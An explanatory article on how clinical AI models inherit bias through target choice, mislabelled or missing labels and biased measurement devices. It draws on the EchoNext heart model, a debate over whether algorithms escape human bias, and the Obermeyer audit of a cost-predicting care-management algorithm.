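# How clinical AI inherits bias from labels, proxies, and measurement devices

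## How a diagnostic model is built and where bias can enter

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes data about a patient, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing, and estimates the probability that the patient has a disease. To build one, developers collect the records of many past patients, attach an answer to each record, and run a training procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. People and instruments made those records, and the errors in them can be larger for one group of patients than for another. The model can therefore be biased, although some people think it diagnoses more fairly than a doctor because it has no prejudice and applies one rule to everyone.

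### One model from question to decision

EchoNext, a heart model from Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian, is a useful example because its developers published a small version of it along with the data. The model picks out patients who need an echocardiogram, the ultrasound scan that shows the heart's valves, walls and pumping. Echocardiograms are expensive, so EchoNext selects patients using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are cheap and very common recordings of the heart's electrical activity. According to *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*, a page from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, the developers trained the full model on more than 1.2 million ECG–echocardiogram pairs, and the FDA has cleared it for use.

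To train a model to detect "structural heart disease", developers must turn that loose idea into a quantity the model can predict, called the target. In *EchoNext*, the description of the public dataset, Elias and Finer (2026) define the target as the presence of at least one of eleven findings of moderate or greater severity. These include a main pumping chamber that ejects 45% or less of its blood per beat and a heart wall at least 13 mm thick. These cut-offs are choices, and Elias and Finer note that they may not match every clinical guideline.

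A label is the recorded value of the target for one patient, and training treats it as the right answer. Here an ECG gets a positive label if a scan within the following year showed structural disease, and a negative label if the patient's scans showed none. The scan is the reference standard, meaning the best available measurement of the patient's true state.

The inputs are ten seconds of voltage from twelve leads plus seven numbers, including age, sex and heart rate. Training repeatedly feeds in an ECG, compares the model's output with the label, and adjusts the model's weights to shrink the difference. The developers kept some patients' data out of training so that they could test the finished model on ECGs it had not been fitted to.

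A diagnostic model outputs a probability, which a clinic turns into a yes or a no using a decision threshold, the probability above which somebody acts. Ideally, the threshold reflects the benefits and downsides of acting. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) use 1.5% for diabetes screening, based on evidence that patients above that risk typically gain from a test. Capacity can also determine the threshold. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) ran the small EchoNext model on 45,878 patients from a different hospital. If that hospital could scan only a tenth of them, scanning those with the highest scores first would find 19.1% of all cases, compared with 10% if patients were scanned in random order. Real clinics don't refer patients at random,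 so the true gain would be smaller.

### Measures of a model's performance

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the disease above a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The small EchoNext model reached 0.820 on its own test set and 0.790 at the second hospital.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank patients well and still badly misestimate their risk. For fluid around the heart, one of the eleven findings, Otabor and colleagues measured a respectable AUROC of 0.765, but the model's average predicted risk was 38.8%, while only 0.6% of patients had the finding.

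A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. Out of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the disease. To assess fairness, calibration must be checked within each group, because overestimates for one group can cancel out underestimates for another in the overall results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show this with a diabetes model that used age and body mass index but not race. Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1.15% had an actual rate close to 2%, while White patients with a predicted risk of 1.9% had an actual rate of 1.3%. Applying a 1.5% screening threshold to everyone would exclude these Asian patients, who stood to benefit from screening, and include these White patients, who did not. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs removed the systematic error.

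The false negative rate is the share of ill patients whom a test or model classifies as healthy. It is the most natural measure of harm in diagnosis, but a gap between groups is hard to interpret. In the diabetes model that did use race, the false negative rate at the 1.5% threshold was 1.7% for White patients and under 0.1% for Asian patients, simply because a larger share of the White patients with diabetes had low predicted risks. Paulus and Kent (2020) explain in *Predictably unequal* that such gaps are unavoidable because no imperfect model can have both equal error rates and equal calibration when two groups differ in how common the disease is. In their example, a test catches 80% of the ill and clears 80% of the well. Half of those who test positive have the disease in a group where 20% of people are ill, compared with about 63% in a group where 30% are ill.

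### Where bias enters

Every figure above compares a prediction with a label, and a label is at least one step removed from the patient's true condition. An instrument measures the heart and gives a reading, such as an ejection fraction of 43%. Somebody then applies a rule to turn that reading into the label in the dataset, a 1 or a 0. Bias can enter at either step, or earlier, when developers decide what the label should stand for.

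That earliest decision goes wrong when developers choose a poor proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The best-known case is an algorithm that used patients' predicted future medical costs to estimate their need for care. Paulus and Kent describe a subtler case in intensive care, where doctors might use a model that predicts death to help decide whether further treatment is futile. For that purpose, the model should predict death *under ideal care*, but hospitals can only record death under the care they actually gave. If some kinds of patients mostly go to hospitals that treat less aggressively, the model will assign those patients a higher risk of dying even if every death is recorded correctly, and doctors may then withdraw care from them sooner.

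Labels can be wrong even when the target is sound. EchoNext's labelling rule counts a blank field in a scan report as "no disease". That was reasonable at Columbia, where staff nearly always filled the fields in. At the second hospital, staff had graded narrowing of the aortic valve in only 11.5% of scans. When Otabor and colleagues filled the gaps from other measurements, only 278 of 40,606 presumed negatives (0.68%) turned out to be positive. They could not fill the gaps for two other findings that staff had mostly left ungraded, so they could only put bounds on the model's accuracy. Blanks like these would bias the labels if they were more common among the ill patients of one group. A related problem is selective labels, which exist only for patients whom a clinician chose to test. Chang (2022) points out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that developers often record untested patients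 as healthy.

Measurement devices can also be inaccurate. Pulse oximeters, for example, give wrong blood oxygen readings more often for people with darker skin. Developers may use the same reading as an input to one model and as the label for another, so one faulty reading can harm both.

### Bias, random error and small numbers

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between the thing of interest and the observed label, where the mismatch differs across groups. Many wrong labels don't meet that definition. For example, when two cardiologists measure the same heart wall a millimetre apart, the difference is random error if it has no consistent direction and doesn't depend on the patient group.

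Random and systematic label errors affect a model differently. Petersen, Holm and colleagues explain in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) that if errors occur at random within a group, affecting ill and well patients alike, a model can still learn the correct dividing line between them. It needs more data to do so, and it will look worse in testing than it is because the test labels also contain errors. Systematic errors shift the dividing line, and more data of the same kind will not correct it. Random errors can still cause harm, particularly for small groups. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) reports an experiment with deliberately flipped labels in which the same level of label error changed calibration error about 1.5 times as much, in percentage terms, for the minority group as for the majority.

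Having too few patients from one group is a separate problem, and probably what people most often mean by "biased data", but it may do less harm than wrong labels. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted training sets and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. On a collection of chest X-rays, a model trained on the original data detected disease almost equally well in men and women, with a gap of one percentage point. Removing every woman from the training set widened the gap to 6 points. Keeping the women but relabelling a fifth of the ill ones as healthy widened it to 9. Relabelling all the ill women widened it to 48, but no real hospital would mislabel on that scale, so 9 points is the fairer comparison with 6. The test labels came from the dataset itself, and any errors already in them were left uncorrected.

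Performance gaps can also come from the measurement itself, rather than from labels or the number of patients from each group. Breast tissue can obscure part of a chest X-ray, and Petersen and colleagues cite work in which models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for certain lung conditions. These conditions may be harder to detect in women's X-rays, in which case the remedy would be a better measurement.

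### The label-error formula

The effect of biased labels on a prediction takes one line of algebra. Within any group of patients,

P(positive label) = P(ill) × *d* + P(not ill) × *a*

where *d* is the group's detection rate, the share of its ill patients whose records show the illness, and *a* is its false-alarm rate, the share of its well patients whose records wrongly show it. Training fits the left-hand side. The patient cares about P(ill). The two are equal when *d* is 1 and *a* is 0, and otherwise they usually come apart. Even a small false-alarm rate counts for a good deal when most people are well: if 20% are ill, a false-alarm rate of 5% adds four percentage points to the share of positive labels.

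In an invented example, 20% of the patients in each of two groups are ill. Doctors record the illness in 90% of the ill patients in group A and 60% of those in group B, and never record it in a healthy patient. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses this kind of one-sided error, in which true positives are labelled negative. Suppose the model's inputs reveal nothing useful except a patient's group, and the model fits the labels perfectly.

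| Invented example, per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 200 | 200 |
| Ill according to the records | 180 | 120 |
| Risk predicted by a perfect model of the labels | 18% | 12% |
| Decision at a 15% threshold | treat | do not treat |
| Ill patients left untreated | 0 | 200 |

The doctors missed 40% of the ill patients in group B. The model fits their labels accurately and adds no bias of its own, but it leaves all the ill patients in group B untreated. Missed diagnoses lower the predicted probabilities, and a treatment threshold can then exclude every ill patient in a group, even if doctors missed only some of them.

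The example depends on the model being able to tell the groups apart. If nothing in the inputs distinguished them, and they were of equal size, it would predict 15% for everyone, and both groups would share the error. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports experiments that support this. The researchers mislabelled a quarter of one group's ill patients as healthy. The model's performance on that group mostly recovered where the images gave little clue to group membership, because the model learned the right pattern from the other group's correct labels. The easier the groups were to tell apart, the worse the model performed on the mislabelled group. Leaving race or sex out of the inputs therefore offers no protection if the model can infer it from the image. In the chest X-ray data that Ceccon and colleagues used, a classifier could identify sex from the image with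 an AUROC of 0.998.

### Why the same labels cannot expose the fault

Suppose the developers of the invented model test it on new patients from the same hospitals. In group B it predicts 12%, and 12% of the new patients have a positive label. Calibration is perfect in both groups. An auditor would notice that nobody in group B gets treated and that the false negative rate, computed from the labels, differs greatly between the groups, but would find the same things if group B were healthier. A group with 20% illness and 60% detection produces the same labels as one with 12% illness and perfect detection (0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 × 1.00), so no statistic computed from those labels can distinguish the two situations.

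If doctors miss 40% of group B's ill patients regardless of their other features, a model trained on their diagnoses will predict 0.6 of the true risk for every patient in the group, and adding more input features would not correct this. The model still ranks patients within the group correctly, so even an AUROC computed separately for each group from true diagnoses would not reveal the error.

Petersen and colleagues call label bias "fundamentally unobservable" from purely observational data, and Paulus and Kent conclude that recognising it requires outside knowledge of how the data were produced. In practice, this means measuring some patients with a second method.

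By comparing two sets of labels, researchers have shown how misleading one set can be. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) used breast MRI scans on which both radiologists and a computer program had outlined the tumours. Their model did worse on younger women. The gap between the best- and worst-served age groups was 40% larger when measured against the program's outlines than against the radiologists' outlines, so the flawed labels exaggerated the problem. When they trained a model on the program's outlines instead, the gap measured against the radiologists' outlines grew by 66%.

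*False Confidence* (2026) reports a similar comparison for neck scans. The researchers ran 63 statistical tests for unequal performance on one fixed set of predictions. None was significant with expert labels, but 11 were with machine-made labels. The model and the machine-made labels both derived partly from the same expert labels, so they agreed unusually closely. This reduced the random variation in the results, and a clinically negligible difference between age groups became statistically significant. The paper recommends validating only on the expert-labelled cases, which assumes that the dataset's publisher has identified them.

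## Three views on whether machine diagnosis escapes human bias

People disagree about whether to call a model biased if it copies doctors' missed diagnoses, and about what to do with such a model. Some think models escape human bias because they apply one rule to everyone. Others reply that models inherit the bias and make it harder to see. A third group agrees that models inherit bias but thinks it is easier to find and correct in a model than in a person.

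### The case that machines escape bias

Pedro Domingos, a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington, put this view bluntly in The Spectator's *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), writing that algorithms are "mathematically incapable of bias". The article is a polemic against new ethics rules at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and discusses algorithms in general rather than medicine. Domingos argues that a machine-learning algorithm is a complicated formula that contains no concept of race, gender or social class, so it can no more be racist than *y* = *ax* + *b* can. In his view, "debiasing" an algorithm means adding a bias in favour of chosen groups, which makes the algorithm worse at its job. One of his examples is a credit-card model that rejects more qualified applicants so that equal numbers of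 men and women get cards.

The claim that machines are consistent has better support. In *Noise*, an article about scatter in professional judgment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues write that simple statistical formulas are often more accurate than experts, even experts with more information. They say the main reason is that a formula always returns the same output for the same input. Two radiologists may read the same X-ray differently, and one radiologist may read it differently when tired at the end of a shift, but a conventional diagnostic model will give the same reading each time.

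Consistency removes only one kind of error, though. Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of estimates into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Here bias is the average error, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. Suppose doctors underestimate risk for a certain kind of patient by 3 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Their average squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. A model that reproduced their average judgment without the scatter would cut that to 9, but it would still underestimate these patients' risk by 3 points.

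The medical version of the argument is more about where prejudice comes from. In Doximity's *Implicit Bias*, the Harvard medical student Aditya Jain describes interviewing a man in pain who moaned and did not answer questions. The supervising doctor decided that the man looked all right, and they left him alone. Jain could not tell whether the doctor had shown expertise or bias. Doctors bring a lifetime of impressions to their judgments, but Jain thinks AI models could learn from medical data "free from the biases humans accumulate" outside medicine. Developers can also withhold a patient's race from a model, but it can hardly be hidden from a doctor in the same room.

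Human bias is a serious problem, as this view holds, and some of the evidence comes from the view's opponents. *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (Ghassemi and Nsoesie, 2022) cites a 1999 study in which doctors were less likely to recommend a heart procedure for Black patients than for White patients with statistically identical files.

The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks Domingos got only halfway to the key point. In *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made*, a reply on his blog, Gelman observes that if *x* is biased, *ax* + *b* is biased too. If a device reads 3 units too high for one group, the output for that group is off by 3*a*. The constants can also add bias, because training chooses *a* and *b* to fit labels that may be biased.

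Some of Gelman's readers added that "algorithm" can mean either the training procedure, which is the same whatever data it runs on, or the trained model, which includes the values of *a* and *b* that the procedure found. Domingos's claim is plausible for the procedure, but a hospital uses the trained model. Gelman does concede to Domingos that people rarely know how large a bias is, so trying to subtract it can make things worse.

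### The case that machines inherit bias and hide it

The Princeton sociologist Ruha Benjamin made the opposing case in *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), a commentary in *Science* on an audit of the algorithm that used medical costs to estimate patients' need for care. She argues that American medical records reflect a history of segregated hospitals, racist medical teaching and unequal insurance. People's decisions make up the data and shape the model's design, and the model passes those decisions on "behind a veneer of technical neutrality". It can also discriminate on a much larger scale than any prejudiced individual.

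Benjamin illustrates this with Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 with pain and bleeding. The hospital admitted her to its segregated ward, and she later died of cancer. In Benjamin's imagined version, the staff use a modern tool that predicts the cost of care. Because hospitals have spent less on Black patients than their illnesses called for, the tool underestimates how much attention Lacks needs. The staff discharge her, the cancer advances and she dies. The tool is "colorblind," but the outcome is the same as under open segregation. This thought experiment is not evidence, but it shows how a rule that ignores race can still produce results that depend heavily on it.

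Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, and Nsoesie describe how developers miss such errors. They write that machine learning researchers in health have sometimes assumed that the diagnoses in medical records are accurate, that readings from medical devices need no adjustment, and that patients received the right treatments. Any of these assumptions can be false for some groups.

Ghassemi and Nsoesie also doubt that withholding personal details makes a model fair. They describe a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments. It remained biased after researchers removed personal details because it still used patients' past missed appointments, and people who cannot afford transport or childcare may miss more of them. Including race can also do harm. The legal scholar Patricia Williams recounted that an algorithm for osteoporosis care produced no recommendations while the hospital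 listed her as Black. Once she was listed as white, the program continued to questions about broken bones and family history. This is one patient's account of one program, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Bias can arise even when every label is correct. In GBH's *Here's how the data fed into medical AI can help or hurt* (2026), an interview, Ghassemi explains that Black Americans often get health care later than other Americans, so their pneumonia may be more advanced by the time they have a chest X-ray. A model trained on those X-rays can learn to identify pneumonia in Black patients only when they are much sicker, and would then miss early cases. Ghassemi gave no figures, so the interview supports the mechanism but not any particular size of effect.

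In Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026), Rennie Naidoo warns that an apparently objective assessment of need in southern Africa may instead reflect who can reach a clinic. According to the article, a South African tuberculosis programme that used AI to help read chest X-rays had covered more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics by December 2024. A systematic fault in one widely used model could affect far more patients than a fault in one radiologist's judgment.

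Hospitals often answer concerns about bias by promising that a doctor will check the model's output. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call this more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection. They argue that clinicians work under constraints that keep them from questioning the output properly. They add that a system built around a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will overlook harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

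### The case that a model's bias is easier to find and fix

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan co-wrote the audit that Benjamin discussed and, earlier, a well-known study of racial discrimination in hiring. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, a *New York Times* column, Mullainathan (2019) compares the work that each study took.

For the hiring study, Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés and gave a random half of them distinctively Black names. Résumés with White names got 50% more callbacks. The researchers spent months collecting advertisements, faxing résumés and setting up phone numbers with voicemail before they had any data, and they could not tell from the average result which firms had discriminated. The health audit, by contrast, was a statistical exercise. Mullainathan likens it to asking the program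 what it would do with hundreds of thousands of patients.

He also thinks bias is easier to correct in an algorithm than in people. Implicit bias training has a modest effect at best, he writes, whereas the auditors and the manufacturer had both already built prototypes that would fix the algorithm.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, supply the theory behind this optimism. Mullainathan is one of the four authors, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein is another. Their subject is discrimination law, with examples mainly from hiring, college admissions and criminal justice, but the reasoning carries over to medicine. They separate the "trainer", the algorithm that learns from data, from the "screener", the rule that it produces for scoring each person. When the screener's scores differ between groups, an investigator can look for the source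 of the gap in a few places:

- The outcome that the developers told the trainer to predict may put one group at a disadvantage.
- The inputs may be less informative about one group, or biased against it.
- The trainer may have done a poor job of predicting the chosen outcome from the inputs it had.
- The groups may really differ in the outcome, because of disadvantages that arose before anyone used the algorithm.

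Investigators have to infer all this about a human decision-maker from explanations that may be dishonest or, as psychologists have often found, sincere but wrong. For an algorithm, they can look up the chosen outcome and the training data. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, but investigators can run it, change one feature of an applicant and see whether the decision changes.

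That test can detect that a model treats two groups differently but, like any check that relies on the original labels, it can't determine whether one group is healthier or doctors have missed more of its illness.

Kleinberg and colleagues also reject the idea that a fair algorithm must be blind to race. Suppose biased teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. Only an algorithm with access to race can detect that these students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and adjust its predictions. Race data improved Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' diabetes model in a similar way.

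This optimism depends on safeguards. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make it available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) repeats that algorithms as currently used can increase the risk of discrimination. In his column, Mullainathan calls for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors and says that the United States lacked proper regulation in 2019.

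The condition still looks unmet. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, describes narrowing federal requirements and urges hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors. Access is also a weak point in Mullainathan's comparison, because an audit is easy only for people who have the data. The hiring study needed nobody's permission, but Benjamin notes that most analysts cannot get access to widely used commercial algorithms.

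### What all three views accept

The three camps agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Domingos grants that data and data scientists can be biased. Kleinberg and colleagues call it naive, "even dangerous", to treat "algorithmic" as a synonym for "objective". Sunstein is one of those colleagues, which is a little surprising because *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, accuses a later book he wrote with Kahneman and Olivier Sibony of treating AI as a silver bullet.

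Nobody in this debate thinks that a diagnostic model feels prejudice. Domingos takes this as proof that an algorithm is fair. Benjamin considers it irrelevant, because discrimination today persists when designers fail to think carefully about racism, whatever they intend. Everyone in the debate also accepts that human decision-makers are biased, although Domingos doubts that people are as racist and sexist as progressives say.

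Critics of medical AI also see uses for it. Scienceline's *Algorithms can help us combat racial bias if we use them wisely* (2023) quotes Benjamin as saying that technology "can play a role" if people also take the "social infrastructure" seriously. Ghassemi sees great promise in using AI for tasks that doctors do badly, such as detecting breast cancer before it causes symptoms. Mullainathan agrees with Benjamin that better algorithms won't resolve the deeper inequalities in American society.

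Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "bias", which Domingos applies to the workings of the formula and Benjamin to what happens to patients. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a definition that covers both people and machines. They would count a hiring decision as discriminatory if it favoured members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, regardless of intent or of whether anyone considered group membership. By that standard, applying one rule to everyone can still be discriminatory. But using the standard requires a trustworthy measure of who is similarly qualified or, in medicine, similarly ill.

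### The disputed questions

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone used the word "bias" in the same way, including whether it is enough for a model to predict its proxy accurately. Domingos judges algorithms by how well they perform their "intended function", and an algorithm that predicts medical costs well does what its developers intended. Benjamin argues that such a tool will stay biased as long as it predicts costs well, because spending is unequal. Kleinberg and colleagues would examine whether cost was a reasonable outcome to choose. The answer depends largely on whether a better target was available and whether the gap between the proxy and the real goal differs between groups.

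It is also unclear how far labels can be freed from clinicians' judgment. Ghassemi thinks medicine will probably never have perfect data. She suggests that experts could review records and mark where a doctor acted correctly, so that developers could reward a model for ideal rather than observed behaviour. Those experts would also be clinicians and might share the blind spots of the doctors they review. Other researchers train models on what later happened to patients, partly because physicians misjudge whom to test for heart attacks. Those outcomes can also be biased, because they depend on the care patients received.

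Bias can also come from instruments. Jain looks forward to models that learn directly from sights and sounds rather than from "carefully crafted variables", which assumes that the devices capturing them work equally well on everyone. Mullainathan recalls a family portrait, taken soon after his family moved from India to Los Angeles, in which their faces were barely visible because the manufacturer had calibrated the equipment for white skin. He uses the story to argue that a camera is easier to fix than a photographer. But his family learned the cause only much later, even though they could see that the picture was bad. A wrong number in a medical record is harder to notice because it looks like any other number. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, points out that errors in pulse oximeters matter for every AI model that takes oxygen saturation as an input.

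A repair that is possible may still fail in practice. Mullainathan reports that many health systems accepted his team's free offer to help build an unbiased algorithm. That suggests demand, but neither a prototype nor a list of willing hospitals shows that patients got better care. Domingos expects repairs to reduce accuracy, though his examples involve forcing equal numbers of approvals or releases. Replacing a bad target is a different kind of repair and need not reduce accuracy. Benjamin's doubts are about institutions. She notes that Facebook kept approving housing advertisements that excluded racial groups, within minutes of their submission, although its own policies forbade them.

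Most of these arguments date from before hospitals and patients began to use large language models, which learn from text on every subject. Jain's hope that a model would avoid prejudices from outside medicine fits them poorly, since much of their training text comes from there. They can also give different answers to the same question, which weakens the argument from consistency. Community Jameel's *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities* quotes Ghassemi as saying that some patients could get "much less supportive guidance" purely because of the race a model perceives. A language model has no single medical target for an auditor to examine, so disparities are harder to trace to one design choice. However, anyone with access to a chatbot can change a patient's race in a question and compare the answers.

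## A model that predicted cost instead of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a commercial product that American hospitals were using to pick patients for extra care. This is the audit behind Benjamin's commentary and Mullainathan's column. Unlike most outside analysts, they had the algorithm's inputs and target as well as the patients' later medical records, so they could work out where the bias came from.

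### How the hospital used the score

Hospitals call the extra care "high-risk care management". Dedicated nurses closely follow patients with complex illnesses, who also get more primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The audit did not name the product, but Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, and Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* named Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, as its developer.

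At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for enrollment. Those above the 55th percentile were referred to their primary care doctors, who received background information on each patient and considered whether the program would help.

The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its developers deliberately left race out of the inputs.

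Cost was an understandable choice because the program existed partly to save money, and sicker people cost more on average. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer calls cost "a very efficient way to summarize" a person's health care needs, and notes that many datasets contain it in a form that needs no cleaning. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

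The auditors compared the 2013 to 2015 records of 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black with those of 43,539 who identified only as White. Everyone in the sample had insurance.

### Two calibration tests

To check calibration across race, the auditors asked whether Black and White patients with the same score *r* had the same average outcome *Y*:

E[*Y* | score = *r*, Black] = E[*Y* | score = *r*, White]

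They ran this test with two outcomes: medical costs, which the algorithm predicted, and the number of active chronic conditions, a standard summary of a patient's health.

| Outcome | Patients compared | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly costs | At the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average yearly costs | In the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Average number of active chronic conditions | At the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

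The algorithm predicts cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At similar scores, care for Black patients cost only 3% to 4% more. But the algorithm badly underestimates how sick Black patients are relative to White patients. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score.

UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had validated its cost model as "highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare. The model did predict cost well, but the hospital wanted to find people with complex health needs. Accuracy about cost does not rebut the criticism that the scores misjudged those needs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

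### Why equal costs hid unequal illness

The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. When the auditors compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was still $1,144.

The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when patients of similar health are compared. On average, Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but they also had more chronic conditions (1.9 against 1.2).

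Lower spending on Black patients lowers their scores, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose each extra chronic condition adds $2,000 (an invented figure) to anyone's yearly costs, and Black patients cost $1,801 less than White patients at every level of illness. A Black patient then needs 0.9 more conditions (1,801 ÷ 2,000) than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost, and therefore the same score.

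Obermeyer and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier research for the lower spending. Black patients are more likely to be poor, and poorer patients have trouble getting to appointments because of distance, work or childcare, even when they have insurance. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' mistrust. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Both explanations are consistent with the pattern of spending, in which Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

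### How the gap got in without race

The algorithm reproduced a racial gap in spending even though race was not one of its inputs. Black patients did not cost less than White patients with the same score, so the inputs must have carried information about the gap. Otherwise, the algorithm would have overestimated Black patients' costs. The likely source is past spending, since patients with low spending one year tend to get a low prediction for the next.

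Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel explored this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), using a synthetic version of the data that the auditors had released in place of the confidential records. They trained two models to predict cost. One used all 150 available predictors. The other left out past costs and demographic details and used only the 128 predictors describing current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model would enroll had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every program size, the smaller model would have enrolled more of these patients and more Black patients, even though it also predicted cost. They removed past costs, race, sex and age together, so the result doesn't show how much each one mattered.

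They also proved a condition under which an extra input does harm. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the proxy, *Z* the input in question and *X* the other inputs. If the fuller model's prediction is linear in *Z* and actually uses it, dropping *Z* reduces the average squared error on *Y* whenever

E[Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)] is zero, or has the opposite sign to E[Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*)].

Developers should remove an input if, among otherwise similar patients, it shifts the prediction of the proxy in a direction that is useless or wrong for the true outcome. For example, two patients may be equally ill today, but one had higher bills last year because specialists were easier to reach. Those bills are good evidence about next year's costs but may be no evidence about next year's illness.

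This qualifies a claim in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide by Obermeyer and colleagues that Manski (2021) quotes in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*. The guide warns that an algorithm that predicts a biased proxy will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include". The algorithm may be biased whatever the inputs, but they clearly affect how biased it is.

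### What happened when the auditors changed the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own that differed only in what they predicted. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They left race out of all three, trained on two-thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table shows how much of each outcome was accounted for by the patients each model scored at or above the 97th percentile, and what share of those patients were Black.

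| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models look fairly similar on the usual measures of performance, and a developer could defend any of the three targets. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

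The target in the middle row is still a cost. Care management saves money mostly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, while it tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget therefore had a good reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs. That change alone would have raised the Black share of the group by half.

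People usually quote a much larger figure from the audit. In a simulation, removing the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The auditors compared White patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until the next White patient in line to lose a place was as sick as the next Black patient in line to gain one.

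The simulation and the label experiment start from different figures. The 17.7% is for the commercial algorithm, which its developer trained on national data, and the 14.1% is for the auditors' own cost model, which they trained on the hospital's patients. The end points, 46.5% and 26.7%, differ for more important reasons. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, whereas a real model has to predict them from the previous year's claims. The simulation also let sick Black patients below the threshold replace healthier White patients above it, but didn't let sick White patients move up. The 46.5% is therefore best read as a measure of how unequal the threshold was. A hospital that retrained its model to predict illness should expect something closer to 26.7%.

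### How much doctors corrected

UnitedHealth also said that the score was only one of many pieces of information, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. The audit contains some evidence on this, because doctors at the hospital reviewed every patient who scored above the 55th percentile.

The program enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each group of similar scores, at that group's real enrollment rate, 18.3% would have been Black. The difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.83). If it had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2% would have been Black.

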